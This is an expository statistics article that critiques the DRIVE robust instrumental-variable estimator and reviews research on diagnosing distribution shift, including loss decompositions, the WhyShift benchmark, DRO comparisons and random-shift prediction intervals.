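Qu and Kwon call this a square-root ridge problem, after ridge regression, which adds a multiple of ‖β‖² to the squared error without taking square roots. The problem is convex and has a single solution, which standard software can find quickly. At ρ = 0 the solution is the TSLS estimate. Most descriptions of TSLS leave Y unprojected. This gives the same answer when there is no penalty, but projecting Y is essential when there is one.

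### Broken assumptions as distances

To justify the Wasserstein distance, Qu and Kwon use a model in which Z and the confounder U are independent standard normal variables:

Y = β₀X + ηZ + U

X = γZ + U

The instrument is invalid if its direct effect η is not zero, and weak if γ is close to zero. The distance that the distribution of (X, Y) moves when an assumption fails is calculated for each value z of the instrument and then averaged over z.

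A direct effect raises every outcome at z by ηz and leaves the spread alone, so the distance is |ηz|. The average of |Z| is √(2/π) ≈ 0.80, which makes the average distance 0.80|η|. Weakening the instrument from γ to almost nothing moves X by γz and Y by β₀γz, an average distance of 0.80√(1 + β₀²)|γ|. For uneven noise, they let the standard deviation of U be 1 + α|Z| instead of 1. Y responds to U by β₀ + 1 times as much as X does, and the average distance is 0.80√(1 + (β₀ + 1)²)α. (The paper prints β₀² for β₀ in this last formula, apparently by mistake. The two agree when β₀ = 1.)

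In each case the distance is proportional to the size of the violation, so a ball of the right radius will contain the distribution that valid, strong instruments would have produced. It will also contain many other distributions, including those with violations of the same size in the opposite direction. The distances don't determine whether optimizing for the worst case over all of them gives a better estimate.

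### Why a fixed penalty can leave the estimate alone

Qu and Kwon proved that, with valid instruments, DRIVE converges to the causal effect β₀ for any fixed penalty ρ up to the smallest eigenvalue of γᵀΣ_Zγ, where Σ_Z is the covariance matrix of the instruments. This eigenvalue is the variance that the instruments explain in the combination of inputs they explain least well. For one instrument and one input, it is γ²Var(Z). A penalty that does not shrink as the sample grows normally leaves an estimate biased, however large the sample. For example, if the true slope is 1, the ordinary ridge objective (b − 1)² + ρb² has its minimum at 1/(1 + ρ), which is below 1 for every positive ρ.

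The proof relies on the noise disappearing from the projected data. Ŷ − β₀ᵀX̂ is the projection of the error ε on the instruments. If the instruments are valid, its mean square goes to zero as the sample grows. The objective therefore approaches

√[(β − β₀)ᵀγᵀΣ_Zγ(β − β₀)] + √(ρ(‖β‖² + 1))

When ρ is within the bound, the first term is at least √ρ‖β − β₀‖. The objective divided by √ρ is therefore at least the distance from (β₀, 1) to (β, 1) plus the distance from (β, 1) to the origin. By the triangle inequality, this sum is at least the distance from (β₀, 1) to the origin, with equality only when β = β₀, so β₀ is the only minimizer. The constant 1 in the penalty guarantees uniqueness. Without it, every point on the line segment between β₀ and zero could also minimize the objective.

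In the earlier example with the lottery Z and hidden motivation H, where γ, Var(Z) and β₀ are all 1, the limiting objective is

|b − 1| + √(ρ(b² + 1))

The first term has a sharp corner at b = 1. Moving b below 1 raises that term by 1 per unit and, near b = 1, lowers the penalty by √(ρ/2) per unit, so the minimum stays at b = 1 for ρ up to 2. At ρ = 5 the minimum is at b = 0.5, where the objective is 3, compared with 3.16 at b = 1. The theorem guarantees consistency only up to ρ = 1. With one input, the exact threshold is γ²Var(Z)(1 + 1/β₀²), so the theorem's bound is sufficient but not necessary.

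Projecting Y creates the corner. If we used the raw outcomes, the first term would become √(5 + (b − 1)²), because it would still include the variation in earnings that the lottery does not explain. This curve is rounded at the bottom, so any penalty would move the minimum. At ρ = 1, the slope would be 0.31 instead of 1.

### When DRIVE and TSLS are the same estimate

Qu and Kwon describe a fixed penalty with no lasting bias as "the best of both worlds". But the same geometry means that the penalty can leave the estimate unchanged. When there are as many instruments as inputs, the TSLS estimate fits the projected data perfectly in a sample of any size. Its loss is therefore zero, and the argument about the detour applies with that estimate in place of β₀. DRIVE then equals TSLS exactly for every ρ up to the smallest eigenvalue of the estimated matrix, whether or not the instruments are valid.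 Qu and Kwon state a weaker corollary, that the two estimates have the same large-sample distribution when there is one instrument and one input.

With one instrument and one input, we can write down the estimate for larger ρ as well. Let λ be the estimated value of γ²Var(Z). Once ρ exceeds λ, DRIVE caps the size of the TSLS slope at

√(λ/(ρ − λ))

DRIVE leaves the TSLS slope unchanged if its magnitude is below the cap, and otherwise replaces it with the cap, keeping the sign. This helps when the instrument is weak, because TSLS can then produce very large values. For example, if λ = 0.01 and ρ = 0.25, DRIVE never returns a slope larger than 0.20 in magnitude. But when the cap applies, ρ and the first stage determine the size of the estimate, and the outcomes affect only its sign.

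This also undermines Qu and Kwon's proposed diagnostic, which is to compare DRIVE with TSLS and question the instrument's validity if the estimates differ substantially. With one instrument and a ρ within the theorem's bound, the estimates cannot differ, however invalid the instrument is.

The comparison tells us more when there are more instruments than inputs, because the instruments can then disagree. Suppose two independent lotteries each have variance 1 and raise attendance equally, so that X = Z₁ + Z₂ + H, and the second also affects earnings directly:

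Y = X + 0.5Z₂ + H + e

The first lottery alone implies a slope of 1 and the second a slope of 1.5. TSLS averages them to 1.25. No single slope fits the projected data perfectly, so the corner in DRIVE's objective is rounded, and with ρ = 1 DRIVE gives 1.10 even in an unlimited sample. That is closer to the true effect of 1. If the direct effect is −0.5 instead, TSLS gives 0.75 and DRIVE gives 0.65, which is further away. DRIVE shrinks the slope when the instruments disagree, whether or not this brings it closer to the true effect.

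When all the instruments are valid, their estimates differ only because of sampling error. The shrinkage is then of order 1/√n, like the sampling error, and both vanish as the sample grows.

### Choosing the radius

Qu and Kwon give two rules for choosing ρ. The simpler one sets ρ to a fraction of the consistency bound, estimated from the first stage. They point out that this rule does not depend on how invalid the instruments are, and that with weak instruments it makes ρ so small that DRIVE may have the same problems as TSLS. When there are as many instruments as inputs, DRIVE with this rule is the same as TSLS.

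Their other rule for choosing the penalty uses the bootstrap. Starting from an estimate such as TSLS, the analyst computes the residuals in the projected data, resamples them many times, and measures how strongly each resample correlates with the fitted inputs. The analyst uses a high quantile of these measurements to set the penalty, computes a new estimate and new residuals, and repeats the steps until the penalty converges. In Qu and Kwon's experiments, the penalty converged quickly from any starting point and grew as the instrument became more correlated with the confounder. They also prove that the quantile goes to zero in large samples when the instruments are valid.

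No rule of this kind can be reliable with a single instrument. In the earlier example of employers who are impressed by lottery winners, the causal effect is 1 and the TSLS slope is 1.5, but a world with a valid instrument and a causal effect of 1.5 produces identical data. A rule that computes ρ from those data must choose the same ρ in both worlds. If it chooses ρ = 2, the cap is 1, so DRIVE recovers the causal effect in the first world and misses it by 0.5 in the second. Choosing ρ to match the size of the violation does not help either. In the first world, the projected data lie at a squared distance of 0.25 from the data that a valid instrument would have produced. A ball with ρ = 0.25 is therefore just large enough to include the valid-instrument data, but the DRIVE slope at that ρ is still 1.5.

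An analyst needs more information to tell the two worlds apart. *Robustness Against Weak or Invalid Instruments* (Guo, Zheng and Bühlmann, 2026) uses curvature in the relation between the instrument and the treatment. If attendance rises along a curve as Z increases, and any direct effect of Z on earnings is linear, then any curvature in the relation between Z and earnings must come through attendance. This method requires a curved first stage and a correct assumption about the form of the direct effect, but unlike a Wasserstein ball, it uses evidence about the direction of the estimate's error.

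### Simulations with invalid instruments

Qu and Kwon tested DRIVE on simulated data with 2,000 cases and a true effect of 1, using the bootstrap rule for ρ and repeating each setting 500 times. They made the instruments invalid by giving them a direct effect η on the outcome, letting the confounder influence them with strength β_UZ, or doing both. The instruments were strong throughout. The table gives the mean squared error of the estimated effect in five of their seven settings. Ridge TSLS is TSLS with an ordinary ridge penalty, which they chose by cross-validation on prediction error.

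| Violation | DRIVE | TSLS | Ridge TSLS | OLS | Anchor regression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| η = 0.4 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| η = 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| η = 0.4 and β_UZ = 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| η = 0.8 and β_UZ = 0.8 | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.38 |

With valid instruments, DRIVE matches TSLS. It can greatly improve a causal estimate when the instruments are bad. In the most invalid setting, its error is about a sixth of the TSLS error and well under half of the OLS error.

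However, every violation in these simulations has the same sign. If the instruments raise X, then a positive η, a positive β_UZ and the confounding all push the estimate above 1. Anchor regression cannot correct this, because its estimate lies between those of OLS and TSLS, which are both too high. A method that shrinks the estimate towards zero will do well if it shrinks it enough. Ridge TSLS also shrinks the estimate but barely improves on TSLS, probably because cross-validation picks the penalty that predicts best, and the biased slope predicts well in the data it was fitted to.

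A fair test would include negative direct effects. In the one-lottery example with a direct effect of −0.5, TSLS gives 0.5. DRIVE gives the same estimate until ρ reaches 5 and then lowers it further. Shrinkage may be sensible for analysts who know the probable direction of their bias. Economists, for instance, often expect confounding to exaggerate the benefits of a training course. But the improvement then comes from their knowledge of the direction, which is not built into the Wasserstein ball.

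### Predicting wages in other regions

The evidence on prediction under shift comes from a data set that the economist David Card used in 1993 to estimate how much an extra year of schooling raises wages. According to *Causality and Generalizability* (2021), the relevant part covers 3,010 young American men with a recorded wage and education level in 1976, and the instrument is whether they lived near a four-year college in 1966. Living near a college makes it cheaper to attend one, and Card's analysis assumes that it affects wages only through schooling.

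Qu and Kwon ranked the nine regions in the data by average years of schooling. They fitted each method on some regions and measured its mean squared error in others, where average schooling could differ by more than a year. The top three regions have 841 men, the middle three 922 and the bottom three 1,247.

| Fitted on | Tested on | OLS | TSLS | Ridge TSLS | DRIVE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
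| Bottom 3 | Top 3 | 0.444 | 0.537 | 0.421 | 0.364 |
| Bottom 3 | Top 6 | 0.451 | 1.064 | 0.430 | 0.371 |
| Top 6 | Bottom 3 | 0.390 | 0.584 | 0.377 | 0.356 |
| Top 3 | Bottom 3 | 0.389 | 1.99 | 0.344 | 0.355 |
| Top 3 | Middle 3 | 0.328 | 3.18 | 0.361 | 0.364 |
| Middle 3 | Top 3 | 0.332 | 0.410 | 0.332 | 0.332 |
| Middle 3 | Bottom 3 | 0.416 | 0.538 | 0.386 | 0.363 |
| Middle 3 | Highest and lowest | 0.395 | 2.47 | 0.355 | 0.362 |
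| Middle 3 | Top 3 and bottom 3 | 0.396 | 0.451 | 0.366 | 0.358 |

DRIVE has a lower error than OLS in seven of the nine comparisons, by between 8% and 18%. The two methods tie in one comparison, and DRIVE's error is 11% higher in the other. Qu and Kwon say that DRIVE consistently beats or matches the next-best method, but that last case is an exception. They also stress that DRIVE beats anchor regression, a method built for prediction under shift. But the errors of anchor regression are within 0.001 of the OLS errors in every row, so this is effectively a second comparison with OLS.

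Ridge TSLS, which has no Wasserstein ball, beats OLS in the same seven comparisons as DRIVE, ties in the same one and loses in the same one. DRIVE does better than ridge TSLS in five of the nine comparisons, sometimes by a clear margin, and worse in three, so its form of penalty or its choice of ρ may well add something. Still, most of the pattern seems to come from shrinking an instrumental-variable estimate, which both methods do.

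That estimate badly needed shrinking because it was so unstable. The TSLS errors of 3.18 and 2.47 have standard errors of 1.21 and 1.81, whereas DRIVE's standard errors never exceed 0.005. The instrument seems to be weak, and weaker still when only some of the regions are used. *Causality and Generalizability* reports that even on the full data of 3,010 men, a standard test does not reject the OLS estimate of the return to schooling, so the full sample may also be too small for the instrument to establish that OLS is biased. There is less reason to suspect that the instrument is invalid. *IV Regressions without Exclusion Restrictions* (2023) included college proximity in the wage equation to test whether it affects wages directly, and found support for treating it as a valid instrument.

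An analyst can also stabilize TSLS without a Wasserstein ball or a ridge penalty. In *Robust Instrumental Variables*, Kock and Preinerstorfer (2026) show that ordinary TSLS estimates can be far from their target in finite samples even when the data are clean, and give a variant with guarantees against large deviations.

The nine comparisons are not independent, because they reuse the same three groups of men. All seven of DRIVE's wins over OLS involve at least one of the three least-educated regions, in the fit or in the test, while the tie and the loss involve none of them. This could mean that DRIVE helps when the shift is large, as Qu and Kwon believe, or that something particular to those regions makes OLS predict badly there. A random split of the same data would help distinguish these explanations, since any advantage that remained could not be due to a shift between regions.

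The errors are also oddly large. Log hourly wages in Card's data have a standard deviation of about 0.44, or a variance of about 0.20. If the table uses log wages on that scale, predicting the average wage for everyone would probably have beaten every method in it. Any method that shrinks the slopes toward zero will then look good, whatever its justification.

### A shift with a valid instrument

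We can isolate the ball's effect under a shift by returning to the example with one lottery. The instrument there is valid and the sample is unlimited, so neither invalidity nor weakness of the instrument affects the errors. The errors follow the same formula as before, so the OLS and TSLS rows are unchanged.

| Predictor | Slope | Error in training | Error if Var(Z) = 3 | Error if Var(Z) = 9 | Error if Var(H) = 3 |
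| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLS | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 2 |
| TSLS, or DRIVE with ρ up to 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| DRIVE, ρ = 3 | 0.71 | 2.76 | 2.93 | 3.44 | 6.10 |
| DRIVE, ρ = 5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 4 | 5.5 | 8 |

Up to ρ = 2, DRIVE gives the same estimate as TSLS. At larger ρ, it predicts worse than TSLS in every column because its slope falls below 1. Changes in Z do no harm at a slope of 1, and higher slopes make use of the link between attendance and motivation. At ρ = 5, DRIVE's slope is as far below 1 as the OLS slope is above it. DRIVE is then as exposed to changes in Z as OLS is and much more exposed to changes in H, so it predicts worse than both OLS and TSLS.

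The ball contains distributions of fitted values, but a predictor has to work on real people. With ρ = 0.25 and a slope of 1, the worst-case squared error in the ball is 0.5, while the same slope has an error of 2 in the training population. The difference comes from motivation and noise, which projection removed. In this example, the squared Wasserstein distance from the projected data to the training population is at least 2.52, so no ball small enough to leave the slope at 1 contains even the training population.

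Qu and Kwon make the corresponding objection to anchor regression. They say that its set of distributions does not contain the training distribution for any finite strength of shift. But they define the set without the noise term and treat the shift as a fixed vector. The original theorem allows the shift to be random, in which case the set contains the training distribution whenever γ is at least 1.

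Correcting an invalid instrument does not improve prediction here either. In the example where lottery winners impress employers, setting ρ = 2 lowers the slope from 1.5 to the true causal effect of 1. As we saw earlier, the causal slope predicts worse than the TSLS slope when only Z shifts.

DRIVE can still help under a shift in small samples, because an error in the slope increases prediction error more when Z varies more. Suppose the instrument is valid, but a small sample happens to give a TSLS slope of 2. If Var(Z) is 9 in the target population, the prediction error is 10. With λ = 1 and ρ = 1.44, DRIVE caps the slope at 1.5 and the error falls to 3.5. If the sample had given a slope of 0.5 instead, DRIVE would have left it unchanged, with an error of 5.5.

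## Finding out what changed before choosing a method

The right correction for a shift depends on its cause. In the lottery example, tripling the variance of either the lottery or motivation doubles the variance of attendance, and the OLS error rises by the same amount in both cases. But the best slope falls if the lottery changed and rises if motivation changed, so anchor regression predicts better than OLS after a change in the lottery and worse after a change in motivation.

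In the talk *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts* (2024), Namkoong objects that the people who design methods for distribution shift make assumptions about the data but "do not check them", choose ambiguity sets mainly for mathematical convenience, and leave the details to the user. The objection is strongest when P(Y|X) changes. When only P(X) changes, one flexible model can suit every population, so a general-purpose method is at least possible. When P(Y|X) changes, a predictor may have to get worse in one population to improve in another, as Liu, Wang and colleagues point out in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023). For example, a rent predictor that ignores the city can fit Manhattan better only by fitting Pittsburgh worse. A robust method then finds a compromise among distributions that someone chose in advance. If the real distribution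 is not among them, the analyst has given up accuracy to protect against shifts that did not happen.

Namkoong helped develop DRO and does not reject it. In the talk, Namkoong credits DRO with practical successes where analysts can describe the shift briefly, such as a change in the shares of demographic groups. Namkoong proposes studying real shifts first and then choosing the set, the model or the new data to match.

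### Splitting a loss of accuracy

Cai and colleagues start from a predictor f that does worse in the target population Q than in the training population P. They need cases with recorded outcomes from both, though the target sample can be too small to train a new model. For each input x, define the expected loss in each population:

R_P(x) = E_P[ℓ(f(X), Y) | X = x]

R_Q(x) = E_Q[ℓ(f(X), Y) | X = x]

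If only P(X) has changed, the two are equal wherever both exist. A gap between them at the same x is a sign of conditional shift. But we can only measure this gap where both populations have cases, because training data without any 70-year-olds cannot tell us R_P for 70-year-olds. Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared input distribution S, whose density is high where both populations are common and zero where either is absent:

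s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

The rise in loss then splits into three terms:

E_Q[R_Q(X)] − E_P[R_P(X)] = {E_S[R_P(X)] − E_P[R_P(X)]} + E_S[R_Q(X) − R_P(X)] + {E_Q[R_Q(X)] − E_S[R_Q(X)]}

The middle term comes from the change in P(Y|X), since it compares the two populations' losses on the same inputs. If it is large, Cai and colleagues suggest looking for a missing input or collecting enough target data to retrain. The outer terms come from the change in P(X). The left term is large when hard cases that already appeared in training have become more common, and reweighting may then help. The right term is large when the predictor does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in training, and the analyst may need to collect outcomes for such cases.

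Take the earlier predictor with error rates of 5% for under-25s and 30% for everyone older, where the share of under-25s falls from 90% to 40%. Suppose that the error rate for older people also rises to 40% in the target population, for some unrecorded reason. The overall error rate rises from 7.5% to 26%. Under-25s make up 76% of S, which gives these steps:

| Inputs from | Losses from | Error rate | Change |
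| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training population | Training population | 7.5% | |
| Shared distribution | Training population | 10.9% | +3.4 points, P(X) |
| Shared distribution | Target population | 13.3% | +2.4 points, conditional shift |
| Target population | Target population | 26.0% | +12.7 points, P(X) |

The split is partly a convention. Without the conditional shift, the target error rate would have been 20%, so we could just as well attribute 6 points to that shift. The formula attributes only 2.4 points to it because older people make up 24% of S but 60% of the target population. Cai and colleagues found that other reasonable choices of S led to similar conclusions in their experiments. Still, the method will understate a conditional shift that mostly affects people who were rare in training.

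Nobody can sample from S directly, so the analyst reweights the training and target samples. A training case gets a weight proportional to q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)). If the samples are equally large, this is the probability that a case with input x came from the target sample, which a classifier can estimate, as it can for density ratios. A simple correction handles samples of different sizes. A target case gets the complementary weight, p(x)/(p(x) + q(x)). In the example, an older person in the training data has a weight of 0.86 and a younger one 0.31. These weights never exceed 1, whereas the density ratio q(x)/p(x) is 6 for older people and has no upper limit. If the classifier can tell which sample nearly every case came from, the samples overlap so little that S covers very few cases and the middle term becomes unreliable.

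Cai and colleagues tested the method on shifts they built from census data. When they trained an employment predictor only on people aged 25 or under and applied it to everyone, most of the loss fell in the term for new inputs. Adding training data from all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When young people were merely over-represented in training, more of the loss came from hard cases that had become more common, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

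Cai and colleagues also used the split to explain why a method had failed. Domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN) learn an internal representation of the inputs in which the two populations are hard to tell apart. DANN classified land use in satellite images no better than ordinary fitting. The training images were from before 2013 and the target images from 2016 onwards. Cai and colleagues applied the formula to the representation instead of the raw images. With DANN, less of the loss came from a change in the representation's distribution, but much more came from a change in how the representation relates to the label.

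The split does not always show which repair is needed. In the lottery example with normal variables, the OLS predictor's expected loss at input x is 1.75 + x²/16 whether the lottery or motivation has changed, so the three terms are the same in both cases even though the best slope moves in opposite directions. The errors themselves would distinguish the two cases, because predictions for people with high attendance are too high if the lottery changed and too low if motivation did.

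### Which kind of shift is more common

Liu and colleagues applied the split to WhyShift, their collection of real shifts. They argued that existing benchmarks hardly test conditional shift. On five standard tabular datasets about people, they trained predictors on the largest demographic group and tested them on the smallest, for example training on white men and testing on non-white women. They then measured how much a predictor's error on the smallest group exceeded the lowest error that the same type of model could achieve there. The excess was small, so the relation learned from one group mostly carried over to the other.

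WhyShift uses five data sets. Three come from the US census and concern whether someone earns at least $50,000, moved house in the past year or has public health insurance. The other two concern the severity of US road accidents and whether a taxi ride lasts more than 30 minutes. They range from about 300,000 to 1.6 million cases. Most of the shifts are between states or cities, and some are between years. Liu and colleagues compared 22 methods, trying 200 configurations of each for every pair of populations, and more than 86,000 configurations in total. They then used Cai and colleagues' method to split the loss of the best XGBoost model, an ensemble of decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. They highlighted seven pairs:

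| Training and target populations | Outcome | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share due to conditional shift | R² of training and target accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York City to Bogotá | Long taxi ride | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| California to Puerto Rico | Income | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Mississippi to Hawaii | Moved house | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Nebraska to Louisiana | Public insurance | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
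| California to Oregon | Severe accident | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| New York, 2010 to 2017 | Public insurance | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Younger to older Californians (constructed) | Income | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

According to the paper's introduction, conditional shift was the main cause of the accuracy drop in 80% of 169 pairs with drops of more than 8 points. According to a later passage, it caused over half the drop in 87% of pairs and over 60% of the drop in 70%. The 80% and 87% do not match. The paper also describes the 169 as all the possible pairs in its settings, but the New York pair lost only 6.4 points, which is below the 8-point threshold. The exact share is therefore uncertain, but on any of these figures conditional shift was the main problem in most pairs.

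Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables are the reason, as in the employment example without education. They note that their data cover only economics and transport, and that medical data might look different. The choice of XGBoost probably matters too, because a flexible model loses less accuracy than a misspecified one when only P(X) changes. A linear model might have lost more accuracy to covariate shift.

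The last column of the table shows how well the 22 methods' accuracy in training predicts their accuracy in the target population. Where covariate shift dominates, the model that does best in training also tends to do best in the target population, so testing on held-out training data is still a reasonable way to choose between models. For the California to Oregon pair, that test is almost useless for choosing a model.

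The latest version of *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), revised in August 2025, covers 8 data sets, 172 pairs, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations. Conditional shifts were again the most common.

### How the robust methods did

The first version of WhyShift included five DRO methods. Two used χ² balls, two guarded against the worst subpopulation of a given size, and one was group DRO. The DRO methods were competitive in three of the seven highlighted settings and did worse in the other four. Tree ensembles had among the best target accuracy in six of the seven, but their accuracy fell from the training population to the target population as much as other methods' accuracy did. They seem to have done well in the target population only because they fitted the training population better.

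That comparison was not entirely fair to DRO, because all five robust methods used neural networks, which often do worse than tree ensembles on tabular data. Namkoong's talk describes an analysis of 10,000 DRO models that separates the effect of the type of model from that of the robust method. It relates accuracy to the type of model, the distance and radius that define the ambiguity set, the type of shift and how the configuration was chosen. The type of model mattered most, while the ambiguity set helped for some outcomes and not for others. In the 2025 revision, Wang and colleagues also conclude that robust methods do no better than ordinary ones, and that the type of model and the tuning matter more than the ambiguity set or its radius.

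Namkoong reports that DRO was unreliable even when judged by accuracy in the worst state, a fairer test than average accuracy for methods that aim to limit the worst case. This may be because the worst-case distributions the methods optimized for did not resemble any real state. In one experiment, the team trained tree ensembles directly on the worst-case distribution from a Kullback–Leibler ball. For public insurance, this improved accuracy in the worst of 50 states but greatly reduced accuracy overall.

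Liu and colleagues normally chose each method's configuration by its accuracy on held-out training data. When they instead used held-out data from Puerto Rico to choose configurations for the California to Puerto Rico pair, both the DRO methods and the tree ensembles improved markedly. Choosing by accuracy on the worst subgroup in the training data was no better than choosing by average accuracy on that data.

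### Adding an input or a few outcomes

For the California to Puerto Rico pair, Liu and colleagues looked for the cause of the conditional shift. They fitted one income model to 20,000 Californians and another to 4,000 Puerto Ricans, weighting both samples towards the shared distribution. They then trained a small decision tree to predict where the two models disagreed. The models disagreed most about graduates in full-time jobs in fields such as management, finance, law and education.

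These jobs depend on communication, and most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish, so the researchers guessed that English proficiency was the missing variable. The census had recorded it, but the standard version of the data set left it out. Adding it reduced the drop in accuracy from 10.3 to 2.1 points and raised accuracy in Puerto Rico from about 72% to about 80%. All 22 methods improved, a much more consistent gain than any robust method gave. The same input did not significantly improve accuracy for a move from California to South Dakota. An analyst therefore has to know the target population fairly well to choose the right input, and the data from both places has to include it.

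If no such input exists, the analyst can collect outcomes from the target population. Liu and colleagues added 250 Puerto Rican cases to the training data of five ordinary methods. Choosing those cases from the group where the two models disagreed worked better than choosing them at random. This was a single case study, which Liu and colleagues describe as an illustration.

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, tested a repair with even fewer outcomes on a larger scale. They used every ordered pair among 51 US states and territories for each of the three census tasks, a total of 7,650 pairs, with 22 algorithms and 261,000 configurations. Their method writes each person's record as a short text, uses a language model to turn the text into a list of 4,096 numbers, and trains a small neural network on those numbers. They hoped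 the language model's general knowledge would make up for some of the missing variables. They compared this method with others that use the original table, including five kinds of DRO, and counted only the pairs where the best method led the next by more than one point.

Without further training on target data, the new method came first in 85% of these pairs for income, 78% for moving house and 45% for public insurance. After further training on 32 target cases, the figures were 86%, 86% and 56%. The further training helped most where the conditional shift was strongest. For public insurance, it improved performance by 1.2 points on average over all pairs, but by 5.4 points in the 500 pairs with the most severe conditional shifts. Even the version without further training used 32 target cases to choose its settings, so these results do not apply to an analyst with no target outcomes.

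### When the target data do not exist yet

Supporters of robust methods can reply that diagnosis comes too late. Duan and colleagues list common situations in which target data aren't available when a predictor is built. A company entering a new region has no records of its customers there, and a new type of cyberattack has no earlier examples. Privacy rules and separate record systems prevent many hospitals from sharing data with the developers of a readmission score. Liu and colleagues concede that their search for the affected group cannot work if the target population is completely unknown.

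In Duan and colleagues' example of the online shop, the company needed about 13 months to record both the inputs and the outcome for a new customer. It could therefore have started checking for a conditional shift in November 2013, two months after building the model, while it was still scoring new customers. A check then might have caught the reversed effect of discounts, but the customers who joined in October 2013 would already have received poor predictions.

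Some decisions have to be made before anyone can diagnose the shift. But a lack of target data is also a problem for DRO, because the analyst still has to choose the ambiguity set and its radius. In WhyShift, the robust methods did much better when target data guided the tuning. Without such data, an analyst can at least study earlier shifts of the same kind. A company about to enter its tenth region can split the drop in performance after each previous move into the parts due to changes in P(X) and P(Y|X), and see which part was usually larger.

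### Estimating the conditional shift from the inputs

Analysts often have inputs from the target population but no outcomes. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) studied what can be learned about the conditional shift from the inputs. They used two large projects in which many laboratories repeated the same psychology experiments, giving 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. They tried to predict the result at a target site from the full data of another site and the recorded characteristics of the target site's participants, such as age, gender, education, income and political views.

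Jin and colleagues first built 95% prediction intervals, which should contain the target site's result 95% of the time. Intervals that assumed no shift missed it too often. Intervals that adjusted for differences in recorded characteristics also missed it too often, and sometimes did even worse, because they understated the uncertainty that remained after the adjustment. Jin and colleagues cite a similar finding by Lu and colleagues, who studied welfare-to-work experiments and traced less than 10% of the differences between sites to recorded characteristics.

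To compare the two kinds of shift, they gave each participant a score φ whose average is the effect of the treatment. If a coin flip decides who is treated, φ is 2Y for treated participants and −2Y for the others. Writing φ_P(X) for the average score at the first site among people with characteristics X, the difference in effects between the sites is

E_Q[φ] − E_P[φ] = {E_Q[φ_P(X)] − E_P[φ_P(X)]} + E_Q[φ − φ_P(X)]

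The term in braces comes from covariate shift and the last term from conditional shift. They then expressed each shift in standard deviations. For the conditional shift, they divided the last term by the standard deviation of φ − φ_P(X). For the covariate shift, they divided the difference in the mean of each recorded characteristic by that characteristic's standard deviation, then took the root mean square of the results. On this scale, the conditional shift was usually smaller than the covariate shift, and it tended to be larger where the covariate shift was larger.

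This result is compatible with WhyShift because the two studies measure different things. WhyShift reports how much of the damage each kind of shift causes, which depends on how strongly the outcome responds as well as on the size of the shift. Suppose φ has a standard deviation of 1 and the recorded characteristics explain 4% of its variance. The explained part then has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the rest 0.98. If the explained part shifts by 0.10 of its standard deviation and the rest by 0.08 of its own, in the same direction, they change the effect by 0.020 and 0.078. The shift in the rest, which is the conditional shift, is smaller in standard deviations but causes 80% of the difference between the sites. This is also why adjusting for recorded characteristics helped so little. The two studies also compare different kinds of populations. The laboratories were trying to run identical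 experiments, while California and Puerto Rico differ in many systematic ways.

Jin and colleagues explain the pattern with a random-shift model. They divide the possible participants into many small groups of equal size, based on both recorded and unrecorded characteristics. At another site, each group's share is multiplied by an independent random factor. Together, these small changes shift the mean of any characteristic by a roughly normal amount, with a standard deviation equal to δ times that of the characteristic. The same δ applies to recorded and unrecorded characteristics, so the shifts in the recorded ones show how far the others have probably moved. Random treatment assignment also adds variation to φ, but it works the same way at every site, so the conditional shift is on average smaller than the covariate shift when both are measured in standard deviations.

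With this model, an analyst can widen the prediction interval to allow for a conditional shift as large as the observed covariate shift. In the replication data, these intervals had the intended coverage. Intervals that guarded against the worst conditional shift of a given strength were much longer, and they reached that coverage only when Jin and colleagues set the strength using outcomes that an analyst would not have. These results suggest choosing the DRO radius from the target inputs, although Jin and colleagues tested intervals for average effects, not predictors. The method estimates the size of the conditional shift but not its direction. In the lottery example, an analyst could not use it to decide whether to make the slope steeper or flatter, because the distribution of attendance is the same in both cases.

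*Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2025) applies the random-shift model to data collected over time and calls the model a strong assumption. Jin and colleagues limit their conclusions to settings like the replication projects, where people try to keep conditions the same and fail in many small ways. If one study recruits students and another recruits only middle-aged people, the shift has a direction and the model may not apply. *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (2026) handles such cases by dividing the shift into a systematic part and random perturbations and designing weights for both. A promotion that reverses the effect of discounts is a systematic change in P(Y|X), and target inputs alone would not reveal it.

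## Does the protected set match the shift?

A robust method's guarantee covers the target population only if the ambiguity set contains it. Without target data, analysts have to choose the set's size and shape some other way. A set that extends in the wrong direction has to be larger to include the target. Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu (2026), in *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, point out that the larger set includes many implausible distributions, and that guarding against them makes decisions too cautious.

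### A radius that shrinks with the sample

The classical rule for the radius of a Wasserstein ball assumes that the analyst will use the predictor in the training population P. The centre of the ball is the sample P_n, which differs from P by chance, so the radius r should be just large enough for the ball to contain P with high probability. (Here r limits the distance itself, whereas ρ limited its square.) *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reviews the rates. With d > 2 variables, r has to be of the order of n^(−1/d), so with ten variables, halving the radius requires 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as much data.

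Later work justified smaller radii. For linear models, a radius of order n^(−1/2) is enough, so halving it takes only four times as much data. Blanchet and colleagues reached the same rate by requiring only that the ball contain some distribution with the same best predictor as P, not necessarily P itself.

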